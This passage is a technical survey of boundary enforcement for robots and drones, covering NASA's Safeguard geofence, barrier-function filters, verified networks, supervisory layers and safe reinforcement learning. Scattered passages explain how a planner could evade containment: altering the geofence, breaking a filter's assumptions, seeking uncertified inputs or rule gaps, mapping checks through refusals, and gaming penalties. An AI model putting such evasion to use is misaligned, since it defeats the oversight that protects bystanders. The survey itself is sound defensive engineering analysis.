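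A separate monitor can enforce the boundary only if it does not fail along with the controller. Dill and colleagues point out that the geofence in a commercial drone usually runs inside the autopilot, on the same processor and operating system and with the same sensors, so an autopilot crash also disables the geofence. Most geofences also depend on satellite positioning alone, and a building that blocks or reflects the signals will often affect a second receiver on the same drone in the same way. If an AI agent's planner can run code on the same computer as the geofence, it might also be able to change the fence.

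In 2010, a Fire Scout helicopter stopped responding to commands and then entered Washington's protected airspace, so an order to turn back could not have enforced the boundary. Dill and colleagues cite the incident to show why a geofence failure counts as potentially catastrophic. An enforcement layer for such an aircraft has to be on board and work without the radio link or the flight computer.

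### How NASA built and flew Safeguard

Safeguard, the NASA geofencing system whose warning and terminate lines move with the drone's speed and height, follows this design. It carries its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter, and can add a positioning system that uses small ground transmitters where satellite reception is poor. Young, Dill and colleagues note in *SAFEGUARD* that the terminate signal, which bypasses the autopilot, can open a parachute as well as cut the power.

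Safeguard's central calculation checks whether a point lies inside a polygon, using two methods. One draws a line outward from the point and counts how many edges it crosses. If the number is odd, the point is inside. The other counts how many times the polygon winds around the point. Dill and colleagues formally specified the main functions and proved many of their core parts correct for exact real numbers. Because computers round numbers, they also ran the code on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Wherever the code and the specification disagreed, they checked that the point lay very close to an edge. A disagreement there matters little if the margin is a few metres wide.

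Young and colleagues first flew an eight-rotor drone back and forth across a boundary with Safeguard recording but not connected to anything. It produced no false alarms and missed no crossings. They then connected it and sent the drone along a street at 8 m/s on a route that ran into a no-fly zone over a junction. At the warning line the drone stopped and backed away. The autopilot resumed the same route, and the drone was turned back twice more. In another flight the team simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning, and the terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the zone. They had the signal trigger a landing to avoid damaging the aircraft, so this flight tested the signal and its timing but not a loss of power.

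In *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) connected the terminate signal to an explosive wire cutter on the motor cable. They made 48 flights, two of which ended with a real cut. In one, which went as planned, a drone flying 30 m up at about 5 m/s lost power near the boundary, fell for three seconds and landed 15 m farther on.

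In the other flight, the drone surged upward when the operator switched to automatic flight, and its autopilot began an emergency landing without holding position. The wind carried the drone toward the boundary while the safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard cut the power, and the drone came down inside the boundary. This result is probably the more convincing of the two because nobody had staged the failure and the autopilot's own fallback action let the drone drift to the edge.

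Both drones fell farther than a calculation without air effects would predict, by 3.1 m in the planned cut and 6.1 m in the unplanned one. Geuther and colleagues attribute the difference to wind, drag and lift from propellers that were still slowing down. Young and colleagues list wind among the factors their stopping-distance estimate did not yet handle well. Two cuts in light wind are not much evidence for setting an allowance.

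### A speed limit that tightens toward the edge

A power cut-off acts once, at the last moment. A software filter can act earlier and more gently, by adjusting the planner's commands as the robot nears the edge. The usual design is a control barrier function, which starts from the function h(x) that is positive inside the boundary and negative outside. The filter then enforces one rule:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

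Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α (alpha) is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In words, h may fall no faster than α times its present value. When the robot heads straight for the edge at speed v, h is the distance left and it shrinks by v every second. The rule becomes

v ≤ αh

With α at 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 m/s from 2 m away, at 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away, and not at all once it is at the edge. If it always goes as fast as the rule allows, the distance shrinks as

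h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt)

which takes it from 2 m to 0.74 m after one second, 0.27 m after two and 0.10 m after three. It keeps getting closer but never arrives.

The filter has to turn this rule into commands. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, set out the standard method, in which a small optimization problem is solved at every step:

choose the command a that minimizes ½‖a − a_agent‖², subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

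The filter picks the command closest to the agent's own that still satisfies the rule. If the robot is 0.5 m from the footpath and the planner commands 1.2 m/s along the path and 0.9 m/s toward it, the filter keeps the first component and cuts the second to 0.5 m/s, so the robot keeps working and slides along the edge. A rectangular yard needs four such constraints, one for each side, because the method requires an h that changes smoothly and the distance to the nearest edge does not. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these filters as fast and minimally invasive, and cites two groups that have applied them to vision-language-action models.

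### When the brakes are too weak

All this assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. To follow v = αh, it has to brake at α times its speed, which at 2 m/s is 2 m/s². The yard robot can brake at only 1 m/s² on concrete and 0.5 m/s² on wet clay. If it is moving at 2 m/s on wet clay, 2 m from the boundary, it has obeyed the rule so far, but it needs 4 m to stop and ends up 2 m out on the footpath.

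One remedy is to reduce α to at most the braking rate divided by the top speed. On clay that limit is 0.25 per second, which would hold the robot to 0.5 m/s at 2 m from the edge. This is safe, but it slows the robot over most of the yard.

It's better to build the braking distance into h. Let d be the distance to the edge, v the approach speed and b the braking rate, and define

h = d − v² / (2b)

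This is the distance that would be left over if the robot braked fully now. Its rate of change is

dh/dt = −v − (v/b) × dv/dt

Under full braking dv/dt is −b, so the two terms cancel and h stops falling. Full braking therefore always satisfies the rule as long as h is not negative. On concrete, with α at 1 per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s may hold its speed 4 m from the edge, must brake at half strength at 3 m and must brake fully at 2 m. The engineer first subtracts the position error and the distance covered during any delay from d.

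The guarantee now depends on an accurate model, an accurate position estimate and strong enough brakes. If the model is based on concrete but the robot is on clay, the true b is half the value in the formula. If the position estimate is off by 1 m, so is h. The brakes must be strong enough for the worst place the robot can reach. On a 10% ramp, gravity pulls the robot downhill at almost 1 m/s², which cancels nearly all of the yard robot's braking.

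Because the rule covers every possible command, a clever planner can get around it only by first making one of its assumptions false, for example by picking up the heaviest slab at the top of the ramp. The guarantee therefore depends on those assumptions, which the contractor can at least list and measure.

Results on robots that rely on cameras suggest that the assumptions often fail even when nobody is trying to break them. The best earlier system in Xu and colleagues' comparison added a barrier-function filter to a vision-language-action model and avoided the forbidden object in about 69% of episodes. If the filter's assumptions had held, it would have avoided the object every time. The failures most likely came from errors in the object's position, which a robot has to estimate from images and which is much harder to get right than a surveyed fence line.

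### Rules about time

A barrier function checks whether the robot is safe at each moment. Some limits cover a longer period, such as "be back at the gate by four o'clock" or "check the drain cover before entering the loading bay". Engineers write these in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as *always*, *eventually within 60 steps* and *until*.

Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, enforce such rules on foundation models, the large pretrained networks that now run many robots. At each step, the models they use assign a probability to every action on a short list, such as moving 0.2 m forward or turning 30°. Their program simulates taking each action and then following a backup policy designed only to satisfy the rule. If the rule can no longer be met after an action, the program sets that action's probability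 to zero and scales up the rest. For example, suppose the model gives 70% to going forward, 20% to turning left and 10% to turning right. If going forward would make the robot miss its deadline, left becomes 67% and right 33%.

The test used a simulated house, where a robot had to find a laptop while also visiting three regions within 180 steps and never entering forbidden regions. With the program, the robot obeyed the rule in all 200 runs of each of six configurations. Without it, the robot never did, as expected, since the models had not been given the rule. The program made the robot less likely to find the laptop, by an amount that varied considerably with the model and the backup policy. With the better of two backup policies, FLaRe's success rate fell from 100% to 99%, while that of SPOC, which had learned purely by imitation, fell from 81.5% to 71.5%. With the other backup policy,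 SPOC's rate fell to 59%.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can satisfy the rule from its starting point and the simulated motion exactly matches the real motion. Both conditions held in these tests because the robot was a point moving through a simulator. On clay, the simulated and real motion would differ immediately, and the program would then use the backup policy, which is not guaranteed to succeed.

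### A small network that engineers can verify

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) splits the controller in two instead of filtering a large network's output. A large network condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1. A second network, with only two layers of 32 units, takes these numbers and simple sensor readings, such as position and heading, and it alone chooses the action. This network is small enough for verification software to analyse. The software looks for regions of input in which the small network satisfies the safety rules whatever the large one sends, including hallucinations. At run time, a shield checks the actions chosen outside those regions.

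In one of their tests, which resembles the yard, a simulated four-legged robot walks to targets in a 16 m by 16 m workspace with a 2 m zone inside each edge. In that zone it must not walk toward the edge, either forward or backward, but it may always turn. The verifier took 55 minutes and certified 82.7% of the possible inputs. With the shield covering the rest, violations fell from 1.6% to zero and the success rate fell from 89.6% to 87.2%. The shield replaced fewer than 1 in 100 actions.

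The certificate is statistical. The verifier aims, with 99.99% confidence, for no more than 0.5% of the certified inputs to be wrong, and Corsi and colleagues bound the resulting rate of violations by

0.5% × certified share × highest visiting density

If the robot meets all inputs equally often, the visiting density is 1 and the bound is about 0.4%. If it spends all its time in one hundredth of the input space, the density is at least 100 and the bound is at least 41%. That may not matter for a robot that is just doing its work. But the large network supplies some of the inputs itself, so a network working against the limit could in principle search for the bad half per cent of inputs and stay there.

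The rules also leave a gap. As the paper lists them, they forbid walking forward in the zone only when the robot faces within 45° of straight out. At 50°, a half-metre step still takes it 0.32 m closer to the edge, so seven steps would carry it across the zone and out of the workspace without breaking any rule. The robot didn't do this in the tests, but proving that a network obeys the ten rules doesn't prove that the robot will stay inside the workspace, and a planner with the goal of leaving has a reason to look for gaps in the rules.

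Corsi and colleagues also tested the method on a real wheeled robot indoors. The robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in five of 18 runs (27.8%) without it. The success rate was 61.1% in both cases. This is encouraging, although a robot with a true collision rate of 15% per run would still have about a 5% chance of completing 18 runs without a collision.

### A governance layer around the whole task

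Filters and small networks act on single movements. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan et al., 2026) proposes a layer that supervises whole tasks. The agent cannot move anything directly and must request a packaged skill, such as "grasp object". The layer checks whether the skill is permitted in the current setting, and can allow the request, change it (by lowering the speed, for example), refuse it or refer it to a person. While the skill runs, a separate monitor checks for violations, and a recovery routine takes over if it finds one.

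In 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorized requests. While a skill was running, it detected 61.3% of violations overall, but only 50.3% of entries into forbidden zones and 24.8% of cases where a person came too close. Two comparison systems that checked requests only before execution stopped just as many unauthorized requests but detected no violations while a skill was running.

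These detection rates are weak evidence about real sensors, because Qin and colleagues set the odds themselves. They gave the watcher a detection probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 depending on the setting, which averages 0.6, and measured a rate of 0.613. The trials do support continuing to watch a robot after approval, because it can get permission for a legal trip and then slide off course.

There is also a proof that no request can bypass the layer, but it assumes that the layer is the only route to the motors. In a real robot, someone has to make sure that there is no spare network port or maintenance interface. The proof also doesn't establish that the layer decides correctly. In one tally, 17 of 507 unauthorized requests passed all the checks and were approved.

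### When stopping is dangerous

Every enforcement layer needs a fallback action. A slow robot on flat ground can brake and stay put, but for other machines, stopping can be the most dangerous option. A drone that loses power falls, and a humanoid usually does too, perhaps onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. An arm may drop its load unless it has brakes that close when power fails. The Zoox car that braked in heavy smoke stopped inside an active fire scene.

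| Fallback action | What still has to work | When it is a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | The switch | In the air, on legs, or with a load held up |
| Brake and hold | Brakes and grip | On a live road, or with a bar already over the footpath |
| Hover | Motors, battery and position | When the battery is low or the position is unreliable |
| Land at once | Motors and flight control | Over people or water |
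| Go to a set place | Nearly everything | When navigation is what failed |
| Hand over to a person | The radio link and the person's attention | When there are only seconds left |

In *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, Ancel, Moore and colleagues had a drone choose in flight how to respond to hazards. The system only recorded what it would have done in the first 61 flights, then acted on its choices in another 54. Its highest-priority response was to land at once if navigation was lost or the battery was failing. The next was to fly to an assigned landing place if the radio link was lost, followed by hovering if an obstacle was within 15 m. When the system predicted a likely loss of control, its choice also depended on how many people were below, though the buildings and crowds in these tests were simulated.

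In one flight, the drone was in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings, above a dense virtual crowd. Its position near the buildings triggered a command to hover, and its position above the crowd triggered a command to land immediately. Landing ranked higher, so the drone began to descend, and the pilot took over a few seconds later. With a fixed ranking, the drone would descend toward the crowd even if there were an empty car park 50 m away, though a controlled descent may well be better than an uncontrolled fall.

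All these manoeuvres also relied on the ordinary commercial autopilot, the component the system was meant to guard against. Ancel and colleagues note that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller for when the autopilot can no longer fly the aircraft. Gentle fallback actions generally have this problem. Cutting the power needs only a switch, but flying somewhere safe needs navigation, motors and control software. The more of these a fallback uses, the less independent it is. Safeguard's two lines are a sensible compromise because the autopilot can act first, and the switch cuts the power if that fails.

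For the yard robot, the contractor might choose braking as the normal fallback, with brakes that spring shut when the power fails. But if a bar is already sticking out over the path, braking leaves it there at head height, so the robot should reverse before braking. The enforcement layer therefore needs a reliable reading of which direction leads back inside the boundary.

### Blocked tasks, deadlock and false stops

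The most obvious drawback of enforcement is that it can leave work unfinished. NASA's drone bounced off the no-fly zone three times because its route went through the zone and nothing on board planned another. A barrier filter can also stop a robot from finishing its task, without any bouncing. If the skip is directly behind the open drain and the planner keeps commanding the robot straight toward the skip, the filter reduces the forward speed toward zero and has no sideways command to preserve. The robot then waits in front of the drain until the planner's command changes. Xu and colleagues note that a filter edits the action it receives and cannot choose a different route.

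Interventions also put the agent in situations it has never practised, which is a good reason to train it with its enforcement layer in mind. In Corsi and colleagues' indoor simulation, the success rate of a controller built on a vision-language-action model fell from 80.1% to 68.2% when they switched the shield on, although the shield replaced only 1.13% of the controller's actions. Huang and colleagues found that models controlling a real robot arm tended to fail if they had learned one standard way of doing a task and a filter pushed them off it. When the researchers used the same number of demonstrations but varied the routes, with some curved and some shifted to the left or right, the share of runs that were both safe and successful rose from zero to 90% in the best case.

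Sending refusals back to the planner, as Xu and colleagues do, is another way out of deadlock and seems to work well. It can weaken containment, though, because each refusal gives the planner information about where the checks are, and a planner with unlimited attempts can map them. A contractor could cap the number of attempts and have a person review the log when the robot reaches the cap.

False stops are harder to eliminate because the same caution that makes the layer safe causes them. According to Geuther and colleagues, Safeguard ends the flight if either of its two satellite sources fails or if the two disagree too much. If each source failed independently on one flight in 100, a drone with two would lose power on about one flight in 50, twice as often as with a single source. However, comparing the two sources lets the system catch one that gives a wrong position without indicating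 a fault. With three sources and a rule that ends the flight only if at least two fail, the rate would drop to about one flight in 3,400 if the failures were independent, which they aren't beside a tall building.

Cheaper improvements sometimes help more. Geuther and colleagues cut the position error several times over by moving the antennas from under the drone to its top deck. Their interface box also had a switch that sent the terminate signal to a lamp instead of the wire cutter, so they could test it without wrecking aircraft. A crew that has lost drones to a bad antenna will be tempted to leave the switch in the lamp position, which would prevent the system from terminating a flight.

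## Training with penalties: what safe-exploration research found

A filter between the planner and the wheels can keep the yard robot off the footpath, but the planner will keep generating routes across it as long as the shortcut is rewarded. The contractor would rather have a robot that doesn't plan those routes, and the usual way to get one is to penalize crossings during training.

### How large the penalty has to be

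Suppose that cutting across the footpath gains the robot 5 units of reward, and that the sensors along the edge record a crossing with probability q. If the penalty is P, the robot pays it on a fraction q of its crossings, so a crossing is worth 5 − qP on average. The shortcut stops paying when

P > 5 / q

The penalty has to exceed about 5.6 if the sensors catch nine crossings in ten, and 500 if they catch one in 100. It has to be set for the lowest q anywhere along the edge, since the robot can choose where to cross. If a heap of rubble hides two metres of the footpath from the camera, q is zero there and no penalty is large enough.

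Delay raises the figure too, because later penalties count for less. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats the case in which an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and pays a penalty C at every step from then on. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. Comparing the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one shows that the safe action always scores higher if

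C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards available per step and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, C has to exceed 0.11 when H is 10, 1.7 when H is 100 and 151 when H is 500. A robot that can doom itself long before it reaches the edge, say by starting down a slippery ramp with a heavy slab, needs a much larger penalty than one that can always stop.

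Crossing the boundary may also let the robot avoid other penalties. Many training programs end the episode when the robot crosses, and subtract a small amount from its score at every step so that it works quickly. If each step subtracts 1 point and the robot is 200 steps from finishing its work, a 50-point penalty for crossing lets it score higher by driving straight onto the footpath. *ROSARL* (2023) finds that, for this reason, the smallest penalty that produces safe policies depends on the size of the environment.

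### Why a huge penalty can backfire

A very large penalty, such as 10,000, can keep the robot from learning its task, because early in training it moves almost at random and sometimes crosses the edge. Even a penalty of 500 can be too large. Suppose the robot delivers three loads per episode and crosses the edge in one episode out of ten. With reliable sensors, it gains 3 points and loses 50 per episode on average. A parked robot scores 0, which is better, so training pushes the policy toward parking. A parked robot gets no practice at carrying loads along a safe route, and may never learn that it could earn the 3 points without the penalty.

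Unreliable sensors also make training unstable. If q is 0.01, a penalty of 500 is only just enough on average to deter crossing, and the robot receives it about once in 100 crossings. The other 99 crossings reinforce the shortcut, and then a single −500 causes a large policy update against it.

*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) reports that large penalties tend to cause rapid oscillation and frequent violations, while small ones always lead to serious violations. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly to changing targets among moving obstacles. They penalized it for entering the safety margin around an obstacle or the arena's edge, for being on course to enter one within half a second, and for hitting something or leaving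 the arena. The drone still gave up safety for reward, and raising the penalties made training unstable.

The same group also found that a penalty could work on a humanoid squatting task, where a well-chosen one did about as well as their own, more elaborate method. But the right penalty size varied a lot from task to task, and they knew of no way to choose it beforehand. An engineer therefore has to try several sizes, each in a separate training run.

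### Replacing the price with a budget

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the crossings out of the reward altogether. The training program records a reward as before and, separately, a cost, say 1 for each crossing. The engineer sets a budget d, and the goal is to

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the total reward that the policy π earns in an episode on average, and J_c(π) is its average total cost. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, argue that this separation prevents an agent from achieving a high reward through harmful behavior. It is also convenient, since the contractor can double the reward for a load without having to recalculate a penalty.

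The most common way to solve the problem brings the penalty back, but lets the training program set its size. In Lagrangian training, the policy maximizes J_r − λ(J_c − d), and after each update the program adjusts λ (lambda), the *Lagrange multiplier*:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here λ is the current penalty per crossing and η (eta) is a step size. The penalty rises when the robot is over budget and falls when it is under.

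Suppose again that the shortcut is worth 5, with reliable sensors, a budget of 0.01 crossings per episode, a step size of 0.1 and λ starting at zero. At first the robot crosses in every episode, so λ rises by 0.099 per update and takes 51 updates to pass 5. If each update uses 20 episodes, the robot crosses about 1,000 times before the penalty has any effect. It then stops crossing, and λ falls by 0.001 per update until it drops below 5 and the shortcut is again worth more than the penalty. If the policy responds at once, from then on the robot meets its budget exactly on average by crossing in every episode of one update in 100 and in no others.

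Real training is less abrupt, but multipliers still overshoot and oscillate. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a second penalty that grows with the square of the violation. This penalty takes effect immediately, while λ is still adjusting.

In some problems, no fixed penalty gives the right behavior. If the contractor's budget allowed a crossing on 30% of trips, the highest-scoring policy within that budget would cross on exactly 30%. But with any penalty below 5, the robot scores highest by always crossing, and with any penalty above 5, by never crossing. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example and gets around the problem by including the current multipliers in the policy's input, so that the robot's behavior can change as they do.

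### What a budget of 0.01 allows

A budget of 0.01 crossings per episode permits ten crossings in 1,000 episodes. If the yard robot runs 20 episodes a day, that averages one crossing every five days, on a path that small children use. The robot could have the same average if it crossed every time it carried a slab down the ramp and never otherwise. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) similarly criticizes training on average cost because the average does not show which behavior caused a violation. Its method lets the agent see how much cost it has already accumulated and penalizes it within the episode.

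The budget also covers only recorded crossings. If the sensors catch one crossing in 100, a robot that crosses once per episode averages 0.01 recorded crossings per episode and meets its budget.

Many algorithms also discount costs in the same way as rewards, so later violations count for less. With γ at 0.99, a crossing at step 300 counts as only 0.05. A robot that crosses that late in a fifth of its episodes is therefore still within a budget of 0.01. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. If an engineer sets a discounted budget to keep the chance of any violation in a 500-step episode below 1%, the formula guarantees only that the chance stays below about 30%.

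### From a research agenda to benchmarks

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by Amodei, Olah and colleagues in 2016, listed safe exploration among five practical research problems. *Safe exploration* means learning by trial and error while avoiding unacceptable states during training. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), which is designed to keep every policy update within a set limit on unsafe behavior. If the policy exceeds the limit, CPO works only on reducing that behavior. That year Leike and colleagues released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test worlds. In one, an agent on an island has to reach a goal without stepping into the surrounding water. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, in which simulated robots drive to targets or push boxes among hazards while the program records safety violations. Other researchers now maintain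 its successor, Safety Gymnasium.

A robot with a low average cost on these tests may still cross the boundary occasionally for as long as it works in the yard. A robot that never crosses after training may have crossed thousands of times during it, which is harmless if it trained in a simulator. If it learns in the yard itself, it has to avoid crossings from the start. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) ties the need for safe exploration to where the robot learns, because a robot that finishes learning in a simulator before deployment can't endanger real people while it learns.

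### Safety at the end of training

Safety Gymnasium's usual budget is 25 units of cost per episode. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable and set the budget to zero. Existing methods handle this badly. With a zero budget, the penalty weight λ can never decrease, so the result depends heavily on its starting value. CPO spends much of its training reducing cost without regard to the task. Their method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction, 75% in their main tests, and can use the remaining freedom to improve the reward.

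They compared it with ten earlier methods on seven simulated tasks, with 20 million steps of training and five runs per task. The table shows some of the final results for Car Goal, in which a car must reach targets among hazards. The two Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty during training, and FOCOPS is a simpler relative of CPO.

| Method | Episodes with no violation | Average reward | Average cost |
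|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 27% | 6.0 | 86 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 45% | 2.6 | 54 |
| SB-TRPO | 66% | 2.1 | 18 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 75% | 0.29 | 16 |
| CPO | 82% | −0.89 | 13 |

SB-TRPO is a reasonable compromise here, since the two safer methods in the table barely do the task or do worse than doing nothing. But after 20 million training steps with a violation budget of zero, its car still broke a safety rule in one episode in three. It did better on easier tasks, avoiding violations in 99% of episodes when the car had to drive in a circle and in all episodes when a hopping robot had to obey a speed limit. CPO did equally well with the hopping robot.

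When Wagner and colleagues raised the earlier methods' cost limit to 15 units, the methods used the allowance on the easier tasks but gained little reward from it. The researchers recommend adding other safeguards when deploying a policy trained with SB-TRPO. They also assume that training takes place somewhere violations do no harm, and they don't report how many occurred during training, so these results don't show whether a robot could safely learn beside a footpath.

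### Staying within budget while learning

Wendl and colleagues address that case with a method called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy that already meets the budget, which an engineer can train in a simulator or from recorded data. The robot tries out its new policy only as long as

cost so far + worst-case future cost under the cautious policy < d

and otherwise the cautious policy takes over. With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the robot may take an action after which the cautious policy could run up another 3, but not one after which it could run up another 5. This resembles the monitor and backup controller of an enforcement layer, except that it protects an average instead of a line. The new policy does its riskier practice inside a learned model of the robot's physics, where crashes are free.

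Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, changing the physics after they had trained the cautious policy. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout learning on all five, and its reward matched or beat that of every competing method that also did. The competitors were the earlier safe-exploration method SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems that offer no guarantee during learning. The researchers then had a real remote-controlled race car, receiving 60 commands a second, learn to reach a target behind three tires. Over five runs, it earned roughly twice the cautious policy's reward and stayed within budget during training.

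Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar result on a race car with a different method, SBSRL. They drew several plausible models of the car's physics from the data and accepted a new policy only if it met the budget in all of them. The budget limited the kinetic energy that the car lost in collisions with the tires. The car improved over three runs and stayed within budget, whereas a version that relied on the average prediction lost more energy in collisions during training. Under this measure a light bump counts for very little, which seems sensible for a car and a tire, but at the edge of a footpath the contractor cares about whether the robot crosses at all.

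Vignola and colleagues point out that a robot that knows nothing at the start cannot learn safely, because it has no basis for choosing its first action. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent can, with high probability, keep every policy it tries within its cost limits if it starts with a policy that is strictly below each limit and knows that policy's costs. If it knows the policy but not the costs, it can estimate them cautiously and the guarantee still holds. If it knows neither, it will exceed the limits, but the total excess does not grow with training time. That excess may still be large, and the proofs apply only to problems with a finite number of states and actions, so they do not cover a robot in a real yard.

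None of these guarantees works with a budget of zero. Li and colleagues require a known policy whose cost is below the limit, and Vignola and colleagues require one whose cost is below it by a margin. Costs can't be negative, so no such policy exists if the limit is zero. SOOPER's rule would never let the new policy act, because the sum on the left can't be less than zero, so the robot would follow the cautious policy forever. A contractor who wants no crossings therefore has to count something other than crossings as the cost. For example, the cost could be the time the robot spends in a warning strip a metre inside the edge, with a small positive budget, while an enforcement layer guards the edge itself.

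### Taking unsafe actions off the menu

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) presents ATACOM, a method that applies the constraint at every moment rather than setting a budget for violations. It changes what the agent's commands do so that none of them leads out of the allowed set. ATACOM is closely related to the control barrier functions used in enforcement layers, but it gives the learner a new set of actions to choose from instead of correcting each choice afterwards.

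Write the limit as k(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state, and let μ (mu) be the room left before the robot reaches it. By definition,

k(s) + μ = 0

ATACOM permits only those combined changes in s and μ that keep this sum at zero, and makes μ change ever more slowly as it shrinks. For a robot that moves along a line and can change speed instantly, the result is that the method multiplies each command by

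α / √(1 + α²), where α = e^(βμ) − 1

and β (beta) sets how close to the edge the slowing begins. With β at 1 per metre, the robot gets 99% of the speed it asked for at 2 m from the edge, 54% at 0.5 m and 10% at 0.1 m. The learner can try commands at random and the robot still won't cross. Machines that take time to brake need a version of k that includes speed.

Liu and colleagues used it to let a real robot arm practise air hockey. The arm had learned in a simulator to score with 87% of its shots, but it scored with 12% on the real table because neither the arm nor the puck moved quite as simulated. It then practised for 3,000 episodes over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back each time. It was worse after 500 episodes than at the start, but by the end it scored with 71% of its shots. A conventional planning program scored with 30%, although it hit the puck harder. The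 arm was evaluated on 100 shots after every 500 episodes, and the largest violation in these evaluations was close to zero. That figure doesn't cover violations during practice.

The best figures on violations during training come from the simulator. When ATACOM had an accurate model of the arm's top speed, 0.1% of training episodes included a violation, mainly because the controller issued only 50 commands a second and the arm did not follow them perfectly. The rate was generally higher when the modeled top speed was too high and lower when it was too low, so when engineers are unsure of a machine's capabilities, it is safer to underestimate them.

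People on the footpath would be harder to handle than the edge of a table because they move. Liu and colleagues also simulated a robot among ten obstacles that moved in a fixed pattern, at up to one and a half times the robot's top speed. The robot reached its target without a collision in 87% of trials when it had each obstacle's exact speed, but in only 24% when it treated the obstacles as stationary.

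ATACOM also slows a robot that is backing away from a limit, so in the example above, a robot 0.1 m from the edge retreats at only 10% of the commanded speed. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, fixed this by slowing only the commands that bring the robot closer to a limit. In simulated air hockey and drone flight, with 15 runs of each experiment, the new version learned faster. Violations were close to zero for both versions, and the new version's were mostly fewer than or similar to the original's, except early in training. An ordinary learning algorithm with no constraints scored higher on the drone task and one version of air hockey by breaking the limits. When breaking a limit improves the score, a penalty may not be enough to prevent it. Magliano and colleagues have not yet tried the new version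 on a real robot.

### Other results on real machines

Most robots still learn in a simulator and stop learning before they are put to work. Mestres and colleagues trained policies this way, using a method that steers each policy update toward the cost limit, then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone with no further training. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The researchers also prove a bound on how far a policy can exceed its limit during training, but the bound requires a huge number of training episodes. By their formula, a small network with 10,000 weights could need about 30 million episodes for every update, if each component of the gradient is at most 1 and the engineer accepts an error of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. They acknowledge that their experiments did not meet this requirement, so the theorem does not explain the drone's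 good behavior in tests.

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, measured how often robots still break limits after safety training. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid, a policy trained with a safe-learning method broke limits on joint position, speed, torque or collision 10.04 times a second. Adding a filter at run time cut the rate by 92%, to 0.80 a second. On a seven-jointed arm, the filter eliminated violations. Going slightly past a joint limit is much less serious than walking onto a public path, and a humanoid has many joint limits to break.

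Simple rules can also be enough. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a physical robot that learns within hand-written geometric limits, without a second robot to supervise it.

### What the guarantees depend on

| Method | What the proof covers | Model of the motion | Starting policy | The limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | The lowest achievable average cost, after enough training | None | Any | A recorded cost |
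| Mestres and colleagues | Average cost near the limit throughout training | None | Within the limit, or the early policies may exceed it | A recorded cost |
| SOOPER | Average cost within budget in every training episode | Learned, with error bars that contain the truth | Within budget under every plausible model | A cost with a budget above zero |
| SBSRL | Average cost within budget in every training episode | Learned, with a known bound on its error | At least one policy within budget, with room to spare | A cost with a budget above zero |
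| ATACOM | Every moment of training | Known in advance; bounded errors allow bounded violations | Any | A smooth formula |

Avoiding crossings during training requires knowledge that the engineer has before training starts. ATACOM, the only method in the table that enforces the boundary itself rather than a limit on average violations, needs a formula for the boundary and a model of the robot's motion. A filter needs the same two things. The contractor already has both at the edge of the yard, so safe training there adds little to the filter's guarantee. Its main benefit is a robot that works well with the filter on.

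### A price or a prohibition

Penalties are most useful for limits that nobody can write as a formula, where the realistic alternative to an imperfect penalty is often no limit. A filter has to predict a violation, whereas a penalty only requires a person or program to recognize one afterwards. For example, nobody can write an h(x) for "don't startle people on the path", but a person could watch recordings of 1,000 episodes and mark the ones in which somebody jumped. Penalizing those episodes requires no model of the robot or of pedestrians.

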